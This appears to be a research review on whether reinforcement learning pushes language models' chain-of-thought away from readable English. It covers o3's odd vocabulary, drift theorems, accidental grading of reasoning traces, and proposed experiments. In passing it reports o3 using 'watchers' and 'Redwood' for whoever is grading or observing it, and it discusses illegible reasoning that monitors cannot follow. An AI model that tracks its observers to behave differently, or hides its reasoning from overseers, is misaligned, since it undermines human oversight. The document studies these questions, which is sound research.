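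Switching to English may also have improved the Greek model's accuracy less, given the 1.4-point difference in the controlled comparison. The Greek result doesn't favour either account, because the optimisation account predicts little change when the accuracy gap is small and the alternative language is rare, and the imitation account predicts little change in any case. The loss of French and Portuguese is harder to explain by imitation alone, because the model had just learned to reason in those languages from examples and still used them about half the time. English also regained its lead in ExpLang, where fine-tuning and a temporary bonus had left the model with an even mix of languages. Example traces can set a model's reasoning language, but in these experiments the new language lasted through long training for correct answers only when the model was also rewarded for using it.

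## Whether reinforcement learning moves reasoning away from human language

Rewarding correct answers can make a model stop reasoning in French or Thai, and it doesn't specifically preserve English either. If another way of writing produced more correct answers, enough training should favour it, even if no human could read it.

### Why a strong optimiser might abandon English

Readable English makes up a tiny fraction of all the token sequences a model could write, and a reward for correctness doesn't favour that fraction. It would be a coincidence if the most useful reasoning trace read like a person thinking aloud. Specialists already invent terms and notation for their work, and a model trained on hard problems for long enough might move much further from ordinary language.

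Yet the traces that outsiders can read are still mostly in English. Commenters in a 2026 LessWrong discussion gave two reasons. One is that reinforcement learning is too weak to take a model far from what it learned in pretraining. If so, DeepSeek's models reason in English because the training can't find anything better, not because the company gave up accuracy to keep them readable. The other is that there may be nothing much better to find. People have invented languages such as Esperanto, but nobody seems to reason better in them.

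The first reason fits the imitation account, because a model that uses English out of habit could lose the habit under stronger training. If English persists because it works well, as the second reason holds, stronger training should not displace it, which fits the optimisation account. The comparison with Esperanto is imperfect because people need a language that others understand, and learning a new one takes years. A model's use of words shifts slightly with every update, and only the model has to use the result.

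Reasoning could also become hard to read without becoming a new language. Many developers penalise long traces, which encourages a model to drop words, abbreviate and give words new meanings.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, turned the claim that the reward ignores language into a theorem. They define a model's language drift as

LD(π) = E*ₓ*[KL(*H*(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*))],

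where π is the model, *x* is a question and *H* is the distribution of traces and answers that people would write. They prove that drift has no upper limit if training only has to keep the expected reward from falling, since a model can change its trace in any way and still give the same answer. Supervised fine-tuning does impose a limit, because the model has to stay close to a fixed set of examples. These results describe what each kind of training allows, and a model could still drift further under supervised fine-tuning if its examples were strange enough.

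They also prove that capping drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. That sounds like proof that English has to go, but their measure covers answers as well as traces. Suppose people get a problem right 90% of the time, while a model writes perfect English and gets it wrong with probability ε. The answers alone then contribute

0.9 log(0.9/(1 − ε)) + 0.1 log(0.1/ε)

to the drift, and this grows without limit as ε approaches zero. By this measure, a model can drift indefinitely just by making fewer mistakes.

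Sullivan and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They argue that if a model kept writing human-like traces on problems people can't solve, it would have to follow wrong reasoning with right answers, so the words would no longer mean what they used to. But a model could also use ordinary English to write correct reasoning that people rarely or never produce, as mathematicians do when they prove something new. The theorem therefore doesn't show that better reasoning requires a different language.

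### The vocabulary of o3

The best-documented departure from ordinary English is in o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. Its traces include fragments such as "But vantage illusions parted" and long runs of words like "disclaim" and "overshadow". According to figures quoted in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025), o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as normal human text does when the model was working on science questions, and 6,943 times as often on tests of whether it would misbehave.

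Such ratios can make the word seem more common than it is. If "marinade" made up one in ten million words of ordinary text, 8,344 times that rate would be about one word in 1,200. The word would still appear in most long traces, even though the problems have nothing to do with cooking.

Other words still appeared in normal sentences but changed their meaning. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya, 2026) examines part of o3's capability training, before any safety training. The paper came from a joint project between OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The terms "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but became more common, and they increasingly referred to whatever might be grading or observing the model from outside the task. Researchers had to read many traces closely to notice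 this, because each word looks normal on its own.

OpenAI also found that the model had come to use "Redwood", apparently from the organisation Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing. Across five tests, the word appeared more often than "OpenAI". These changes show that meanings can drift during capability training, but the result is still jargon inside English sentences. They don't show that the new meanings helped the model solve problems.

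The repetitive loops probably have a different cause. Schoen has since said that strings like "disclaim disclaim illusions" were far rarer before o3's safety training, which included supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces. He thinks this training caused most of the looping. If so, the most famous examples of o3's gibberish are weak evidence of how rewarding correct answers affects reasoning, and the changes in meaning are better evidence.

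A later OpenAI model used more foreign words. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card (2026) reports Apollo's finding that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, about 34 times the share in GPT-5 (0.016%). The share in a version of GPT-5.2 was 0.012%. The words often made sense in the English sentences around them, and they appeared more often when the reasoning had degraded into loops.

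This looks more like language mixing than a new language. The count also misses French and Spanish words, and it gives extra weight to scripts whose words take several tokens. The reported change in the newer GPT-6 Astra is greater compression.

### A shorthand that saves no tokens

In a later analysis of DeepSeek V3.2, 1a3orn argued that compressed reasoning mostly copies human shorthand, although it can look like the first stage of a new language. DeepSeek had penalised the model for long traces and rewarded it for keeping to one language. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model's traces started in fairly complete sentences and then began to drop verbs and spaces.

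The model also abbreviated the animals' names, writing "Dg" for "Dog" and "Fs" for "Fish". These save letters but not tokens, since each full word is one token and each of these abbreviations is two. One passage took 92 tokens in the model's shorthand and 89 with the words written out. If training had produced the shorthand to save tokens, it shouldn't be longer than English. People do save letters when they take notes, so imitation of human notes explains these abbreviations better.

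A spelling mistake in one trace supports the same conclusion. The trace contained 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). The last characters sound the same, and people who type Chinese by pronunciation easily pick the wrong one. A model doesn't use a keyboard, so it presumably learned the mistake from text that people typed.

The length penalty may still have made the model use shorthand more often. In that case, the model would have learned the style in pretraining, with reinforcement learning strengthening it, much as both stages seem to contribute to the use of English.

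### Five explanations and the tests they suggest

1a3orn lists five possible causes of strange reasoning text besides deliberate concealment, which he thinks is unlikely. More than one could affect the same model.

| Explanation | How the strange text would arise | What researchers should find |
|---|---|---|
| Useful new language | Odd words help the model reason more efficiently | Removing the words hurts accuracy a lot, and their frequencies follow the pattern of human languages |
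| Accidental by-product | Training reinforces words that happened to accompany good reasoning | Removing the words costs little or nothing |
| Context refresh | Filler separates the model from a line of thought in which it was stuck | The filler comes in large blocks, removing it hurts somewhat, and models with tools use less of it |
| Random drift | Nothing keeps the language in place, so it wanders | Penalising strange language costs no accuracy |
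| Conflicting habits | Two learned routines interfere with each other | Strange text appears on unusual questions and doesn't increase much during training |

The pattern in the first row is the Zipf–Mandelbrot law. A word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/(*r* + *b*)*ᵃ*, where *r* is the word's frequency rank and *a* and *b* are constants. 1a3orn expects any working language to follow this law, including one a model invented.

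The growth of terms like "watchers" during training is evidence against conflicting habits as the main cause, at least for those words. The nearest test of random drift is DeepSeek's comparison of training with and without a language-consistency reward. The loss of accuracy with the reward was too small and uncertain to rule out random drift. One o3 trace fits the context-refresh explanation well. After many repetitions of "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim", the model wrote "Ok I'm going insane" and "Let's step back", then returned to the question. But a single trace can't show that the repetition helped.

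The removal tests are also hard to interpret, since a model that has always reasoned with certain words may do worse without them simply because the edited text is unfamiliar. Arun Jose, who studies illegible traces and posts as Jozdien, raised this problem in a comment on 1a3orn's post. He suspects that some strange words started as accidents and later became slightly useful, perhaps because each extra token gives the model another forward pass to compute. A small loss of accuracy would therefore fit several rows of the table.

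### How training can spread a useless word

GRPO can produce accidental by-products because it scores whole attempts, not individual words. Suppose four of 16 attempts at a question are correct. Each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If a correct attempt contains "marinade" five times, the update makes all five uses more likely, whether or not they helped.

Over many attempts, though, this shouldn't favour a word that makes no difference. Attempts containing it would be right a quarter of the time, like all the others, so its average score would be

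0.25 × 1.73 − 0.75 × 0.58 ≈ 0.

Good reasoning without "marinade" earns as much as good reasoning with it. For a useless word to spread, something has to upset this balance.

Luck can make useless words more common, especially rare ones. If 1,000 useless words each appeared in ten attempts, and every attempt had a 25% chance of success, about 78 of the words would appear in five or more correct attempts, at least twice the expected 2.5. Training would then make those words more common. Later bad luck could reverse the change, but the reward for correctness has no steady tendency to remove useless words, whereas a penalty on length would.

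Useless words could also spread because a model uses the same weights for many purposes. An update that strengthens a habit of careful checking might also make the model more likely to use a word that often appears with that habit. 1a3orn compares this kind of mistake to an athlete who wins in red socks and then wears them to every important game.

Something like this seems to have happened at Meta. In a comment on 1a3orn's post, Schoen quotes the company's report on CWM, an open-weight model for code. Gibberish usually earned less reward and declined early in training, but according to the report, "it can increase later when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced". The increase occurred especially in training on long software tasks. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can strengthen gibberish, but not that the gibberish was useful.

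*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that correct answers don't always require useful reasoning text. In a model trained only on outcomes, traces that had more effect on the answer were more likely to contain concrete steps and explicit calculations. Supervised fine-tuning made both more common. A trace can therefore be in fluent English and have little effect on the answer, so readable English doesn't prove that the model needs English.

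### Drift on unfamiliar problems

Sullivan and Koller suspect that language drifts mainly when a model has to find a new way of solving problems, not when it only becomes more reliable at what it can already do. They trained three small base models on grade-school maths, using either a reward for correct answers or supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, and repeated each kind of training with five random seeds.

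To measure how readable the traces were, they cut each one off at ten points and had three other small models guess the answer it was leading to without seeing the question. The table gives each model's accuracy and the readability of its reward-trained traces relative to its fine-tuned ones. Negative numbers mean that the reward-trained traces were harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after reward training | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Relative readability |
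|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 |

For accuracy before training, a problem counts as solved if either the first or the last answer in the response was right, because the base models often kept writing further questions. The results were similar when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with matching accuracy. Reward-trained Llama and Gemma models were also worse than the fine-tuned models at following traces from other runs of the same training. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifts in its own direction.

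However, the experiment compares the reward-trained models with models that had copied clear, human-written solutions, not with their own starting points. The reward-trained traces could score worse because the other traces had become easier to follow. A weak model can also write ordinary English that doesn't lead to its answer. In one example, a reward-trained Llama model confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog, which could be a change in meaning or just a mistake. Only Qwen already knew how to do the task, so some other difference between the models could explain why it was the exception.

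### The dispute over what happens by default

In April 2026, Schoen debated nostalgebraist and 1a3orn on LessWrong about whether developers should expect drift. He argues that training for correct answers changes the meanings of words unless developers act to prevent it. He compares the likely result to private notes that only their writer can still read. He doesn't claim that models will invent a language from nothing, or that endless repetition is normal. His evidence includes the terms in o3, Meta's gibberish and the mixed-language traces that led DeepSeek to change its training after R1-Zero.

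Nostalgebraist thinks o3 is the exception. He has read reasoning traces from many model families, including Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, and finds all of them much closer to ordinary English. Some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably had more reinforcement learning. If strong training naturally produced o3's style, he would expect at least one other developer to have arrived at it by accident. In his view, the pressure to be accurate has little effect on the language at current levels, so the starting point and the details of training determine how a model's reasoning reads.

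1a3orn agrees, and emphasises the training between pretraining and reinforcement learning, which often includes reasoning traces from earlier models. That stage can set the style of the model's later reasoning. He suspects that OpenAI trained its GPT-5 models partly on o3's traces, which would explain why some of the same odd words reappeared. The two generations would then count as one piece of evidence for drift instead of two.

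One result that seemed to support Schoen turned out to be unreliable. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, by Jose, found that R1's traces were often nonsensical. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Nostalgebraist (2026) repeated Jose's test on 100 hard science questions, with three attempts each, but ran the model through a different company. The average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. No trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original paper.

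The new host's version of R1 also answered more questions correctly, 40.5% compared with 36.6%. On the questions that had produced the worst traces, the share of wrong answers fell from 78% to 48%. Both companies appear to have used the same compressed number format, so nostalgebraist concludes that the first host probably set up the model badly. Jose called this convincing and accepted that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He still thinks models may get some use out of illegible text, even if clear text would be more useful.

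The correction weakens the original paper's contrast between R1 and Claude, but it doesn't settle the wider dispute. The re-run covers R1, which was trained on readable examples and with a language-consistency reward, but not R1-Zero, which was trained without either.

Nostalgebraist also objects that Schoen's view is hard to test. If strange traces count as evidence of drift, and readable traces can always be explained by an undisclosed countermeasure, no observation of a finished model could count against the view. Schoen replies that models with unknown training shouldn't count for either side. He complains in turn that blaming each strange model on a faulty training setup can also explain any result after the fact, and the two ended the discussion without agreeing.

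Both objections seem right, and they leave very little evidence about what happens by default. The two sides agree that o3's loops were probably useless and that its traces were unusually hard to read. Schoen has good evidence that drift can happen. Readable traces from other developers' models show that a capable model doesn't need to write like o3, but not that training for correct answers alone would have kept those models readable.

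### When developers train on the traces

The problem with those other models is that their developers may have trained the reasoning traces directly. A grader with access to a model's reasoning may give clear English a higher score, even if its instructions don't mention language. The reward then depends on the reasoning as well as the answer.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally exposed some of their models' reasoning traces to graders during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) lists GPT-5.4 Thinking, several Instant models and two mini models as affected. GPT-5.5 was not among them. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) reports that the exposure affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 8% of training episodes for three Anthropic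 models, Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

These shares are small, and OpenAI found no clear effect on how much the traces revealed. But OpenAI wasn't testing whether the grading had kept the traces in English. Redwood Research points out that a small share of an enormous training run can still involve more reinforcement learning than most published experiments.

Outsiders have little chance of spotting accidental training against a model's chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* praised OpenAI for seemingly preventing it, but OpenAI later found its own cases after building a system to search for them.

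Training can affect the language of a model's reasoning trace even when no grader sees the trace. Redwood Research notes that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones, which can pass on the earlier models' way of reasoning. Training a model to write clear final answers can also affect how it writes the trace, since the same model writes both.

These influences are hard to separate in Claude. According to nostalgebraist, Anthropic has said that it stopped deliberately rewarding the content of traces with the Claude 4.5 models, but still began their training with examples from earlier models. Their reasoning stayed readable, which he takes as a sign that a good starting point is enough to keep it that way. Schoen replies that the examples carried over the effects of the earlier rewards, so Claude has never really been free of training on its traces. The 4.6 models are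 even less useful as a test because their traces were accidentally graded.

If Schoen is right that training on traces caused o3's loops, such training does not always make traces more readable. R1-Zero is one of the few large models known to have had no training aimed at the language of its traces. It mixed two languages it had already learned instead of inventing one.

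## Experiments that would separate the two explanations

For most models, English is both the most common language in the pretraining data and the language in which they reason most accurately, so either explanation could account for English reasoning after reinforcement learning. To separate the explanations, researchers need models that reason most accurately in a language other than the most common one in their pretraining data.

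### Giving habit and skill to different languages

A team could pretrain models from scratch on, say, English and Ukrainian. It would use text translated into both languages, so that neither has better material, and vary the share of English from 10% to 90%. It would choose separately which language the mathematical text is in.

The second choice is difficult because if every worked solution is in Ukrainian, the base model will answer maths problems in Ukrainian out of habit, whatever languages the rest of its text is in. The team could split the worked solutions between languages in the same proportion as the other text, but keep the arithmetic drills and explanations of methods only in Ukrainian. The model would then learn which language to answer in from the worked solutions, and the drills would make it better at maths in Ukrainian. Before going further, the team would have to check how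 often the base model uses each language on maths problems, and how often it is right in each.

Researchers have already carried out parts of this design. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) trained models of 360 million and 7 billion parameters on equal amounts of two languages. The two languages shared one vocabulary, and no document appeared in both. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* (2026) varied the proportions of English and Spanish in models of 124 million parameters, with three random seeds.

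*The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) used two identical copies of English as its "languages", so only their frequency could differ. The rarer copy benefited from being trained alongside a dominant one. Similarly, in the crossed design, maths learned in Ukrainian may carry over to English and shrink the accuracy gap the team is trying to create.

The team would then run reinforcement learning directly on the base model, rewarding only correct answers. The training would use no example traces, language bonus, length penalty or KL penalty, and would present each problem equally often in both languages. Zhao and colleagues followed a similar plan in their study of solution formats.

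The table shows what each account predicts, including a combined one. In the combined account, pretraining determines how often a model tries each language and how well it reasons in that language. Reinforcement learning then favours the language in which the model is more accurate, provided the model tries it often enough.

| English share of the base model's maths traces | More accurate language | Imitation account | Optimisation account | Combined account |
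|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | English | English | English | English |
| 90% | Neither | About 90% English | No consistent change | More English, because the model practises it more |
| 50% | Neither | Even mix | No consistent change | One language takes over, but not the same one in every run |
| 50% | Ukrainian | Even mix | Ukrainian | Ukrainian, quickly |
| 90% | Ukrainian | English | Ukrainian | Ukrainian, after a slow start |
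| 99.9% | Ukrainian | English | Ukrainian | English, unless the run is very long |

The decisive test uses a model that writes 90% of its reasoning traces in English but calculates better in Ukrainian. About 81% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one Ukrainian trace, so if English survived, it couldn't be just because the model never tried Ukrainian. If the model started with 99.9% of its traces in English, the earlier growth formula implies that Ukrainian would take about 76 times as long to reach half of all traces. English surviving in that case would be little evidence about whether the reward favours accuracy.

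The team should also repeat each run with the two languages swapped. If the model reasoned in English both times, something about English itself would be contributing, which would be a new finding.

### The closest run so far

No published study appears to have run the full design. The nearest result comes from *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026), a study of how training on one kind of task can damage performance on another. The researchers fine-tuned an instruction-tuned Gemma 4 model on multiple-choice science questions labelled A or B. The model learned to answer A questions correctly when it reasoned in English and B questions correctly when it reasoned in Chinese. It learned to refuse in the other two combinations.

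They then ran GRPO on B questions alone, rewarding only correct answers. Averaged over three seeds, the share of reasoning traces in Chinese on B questions rose from 42% to 97%, and accuracy rose from 38% to 87%. The model also shifted to Chinese on A questions, where the share rose from 40% to 95% and accuracy fell from 55% to 11%. A reward for correct answers can therefore move a model's reasoning out of English when reasoning in another language earns more reward.

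The accuracy gap was enormous, though. On B questions, the model was right 88% of the time when it reasoned in Chinese, and it refused 98% of the time when it reasoned in English. Suppose training had only filtered out the wrong attempts and left the correct ones in their original proportions. If English was right in the remaining 2% of cases, the share of Chinese would have been

(0.42 × 0.88) / (0.42 × 0.88 + 0.58 × 0.02) ≈ 97%,

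which is what the team observed. The experiment therefore doesn't show that training would turn a gap of three points into a complete switch. Chinese also started at 42%, so there was no strong English habit to overcome.

Barzdukas and colleagues also prove that if two options tie for best, the one that started out more common pulls further ahead of the other for as long as a worse option remains. So a habit can determine which of two equally good languages a model reasons in, even if its skill in each stays fixed.

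### Paying both languages equally

A cheaper test would use an existing model and remove English's advantage in the reward. If the model is right 70% of the time in English and 50% in Ukrainian, the checker could randomly withhold the reward from two in every seven correct English answers. The average reward would then be 0.5 in both languages. The researchers would have to update this fraction as the model improved.

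If reinforcement learning causes the drift towards English, the drift should stop when reasoning in English and Ukrainian receives equal reward, and reverse when English receives less. If the model is returning to a habit from pretraining, English should spread anyway. Llama-3.2 would be a good model to start with, because it switched from Ukrainian to English within a few hundred steps under the ordinary reward.

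Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, came close to this test without intending to. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on maths traces in six languages, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, with or without a reward for using the question's language. The table gives averages for questions in Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian.

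| Model | Traces in the question's language | Correct answers | Unfinished attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released Qwen3-4B | 39.8% | 76.2% | 4.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 99.4% | 61.4% | 21.1% |
| Then rewarded for correctness | 8.7% | 60.5% | 0.3% |
| Then rewarded for correctness and language | 99.8% | 60.1% | 0.5% |

The model returned to English without becoming more accurate, which is some evidence against the optimisation account but doesn't rule it out. Reasoning in English could still have raised the reward by avoiding the penalty for very long responses. After fine-tuning, attempts at non-English questions often got stuck in loops, while only 3.2% of attempts at English questions failed to finish.

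The result doesn't look like a simple return to habit either. The released model already reasoned in Chinese and Russian on about 99% of questions in those languages. If training had only restored its old behaviour, roughly 40% of traces would have stayed in the question's language, but only 8.7% did. Each run used one seed and the test had only 70 problems, but a difference that large is unlikely to be noise in the test.

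An experiment that rewards reasoning equally across languages would have to equalise the whole reward, including any penalty for length. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) shows how to measure the difference during training. When a model's group of answers to the same prompt mixed scripts, the answers in Latin script received 0.168 more reward on average. That comparison doesn't separate correctness from length or formatting, but the experiment would only need to bring the total difference to zero.

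### Varying difficulty and starting share

Adding harder problems made Qwen switch from Korean to English, perhaps because they widened the accuracy gap. But harder problems may also change how often a model tries English. The figures in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* imply that before training, English made up 1.2% of Qwen's words on Korean grade-school problems and 2.4% on the harder MATH-500.

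Four training runs could separate the two effects. Brief fine-tuning would make English either 1% or 20% of a model's traces, and each version would then be trained on either easy or hard problems. If only the accuracy gap matters, English should spread further on hard problems whatever its starting share. If only habit matters, only the starting share should make a difference. If both matter, the switch should be fastest with hard problems and a 20% start. At 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts would contain any English, so the switch would be slow.

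*Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (Dobler, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates suitable problems, with matching versions in 14 languages, 94 kinds of task and adjustable difficulty. In their later GRPO study, Dobler and colleagues made a task harder whenever more than 70% of the last 32 attempts succeeded. For this test the difficulty would have to stay fixed, because otherwise a model that improved by switching to English would get harder problems.

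In the GRPO study, habit also seems to have outweighed reward in some cases. For a few training languages, Qwen3-4B-Base and a small Gemma model kept reasoning in the question's language even though English earned a bonus worth half as much as a correct answer. Their scores improved in the languages where the bonus did make them switch to English, so English would probably have been the better choice in the others too. The combined account can explain why they didn't switch if they almost never reasoned in English on questions in those languages.

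### Random rewards

Another way to test whether correctness drives the change is to assign rewards at random. The model still updates on its own attempts, but right answers are no more likely to be rewarded than wrong ones. This is more useful than setting every reward to zero, which would leave the model unchanged.

On the optimisation account, the model should then not drift consistently toward any one language. If it drifted into English anyway, the reward for correct answers couldn't be the cause.

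*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* includes such a control. After training with random rewards, 98.06% of traces were in Greek, almost the same share as before. The real reward didn't change the language either, so there was no shift to explain. The control would be much more informative in a run where the traces do collapse into English, as Llama's did on Ukrainian questions.

The evidence is better for reasoning style than for choice of language. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that rewarding Qwen2.5-7B for correct answers during training on logic puzzles made it write code less often in its reasoning. Random rewards and rewards for formatting had no significant effect. The choice between code and ordinary language thus seems to have depended on rewards for correctness.

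However, random rewards can themselves change a model's performance. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Llama and OLMo-2 models improved little or got worse. One possible reason for the difference is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reproduce the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

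Another possible reason, set out in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), is clipping, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a probability of 50% can rise to 60%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. Random rewards might therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write, including its usual language. Other researchers dispute that the effect is large enough to matter. Running the control with and without clipping, on problems newer than the model, would show whether clipping affects which language the model uses.

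### What could spoil the results

The cheaper tests use models that someone else pretrained, possibly on English reasoning written by other models. The crossed design avoids this problem because the team chooses all the pretraining text.

Starting from an instruction-tuned model causes a similar problem, because a switch to English could just mean that the instruction tuning wore off. All 15 main runs in *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* started from such models.

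Too few seeds could also mislead. In the Greek study, accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs that differed only in their seed. To detect a difference Δ reliably, the number of runs needed in each condition is about

*n* ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × 4.4 / Δ)²,

or 11 runs for a difference of 6.3 points and 40 for 3.2 points. The share of Greek in the traces hardly varied between seeds, but it was already close to 100%. It would probably vary much more in a model that was near to switching.

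Counting words is unreliable too. On Chinese MATH-500 problems, about 19% of Llama's words counted as English both before and after training, compared with about 9% on easier problems. The researchers traced these words to short English headings and technical terms. A test that compared word counts on easy and hard problems could therefore show a drift toward English when only the vocabulary had changed. Classifying whole sentences by language, after removing formulas and names, would be safer.

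Automatic language detectors can also accept traces that mix languages. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) found that models trained with the strict language reward from *Think Natively* often filled their traces with English and Chinese words, with just enough of the target language to pass the detector. *ExpLang* calculated accuracy in two ways, once excluding attempts that ignored the forced language and once counting them all as wrong.

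Even the answer checker can create an accuracy gap between languages. In Greek, seventeen and a half thousand is written as 17.500, and the Greek team's scorer treated such numbers as decimals. It wrongly rejected five of the six answers in this form. Ukrainian also uses a decimal comma, so a checker that strips commas would turn 3,5 into 35. During reinforcement learning, an error like this would favor English because of how numbers are punctuated.

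Finally, small models may not behave like frontier ones. In the study of solution formats, the largest model settled on a different format from the smaller ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* compared chess models ranging from 5 million to 1 billion parameters. A team could partly address the problem in the same way, by repeating the decisive case at several sizes and checking whether the dominant language changes.

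The crossed design also leaves out mid-training, a stage that developers often add between pretraining and reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that, in controlled experiments, adding this stage improved results on the hardest unfamiliar tasks by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone. The equal-pay and random-reward tests need no new pretraining, so a developer could run them on a frontier model before and after mid-training.
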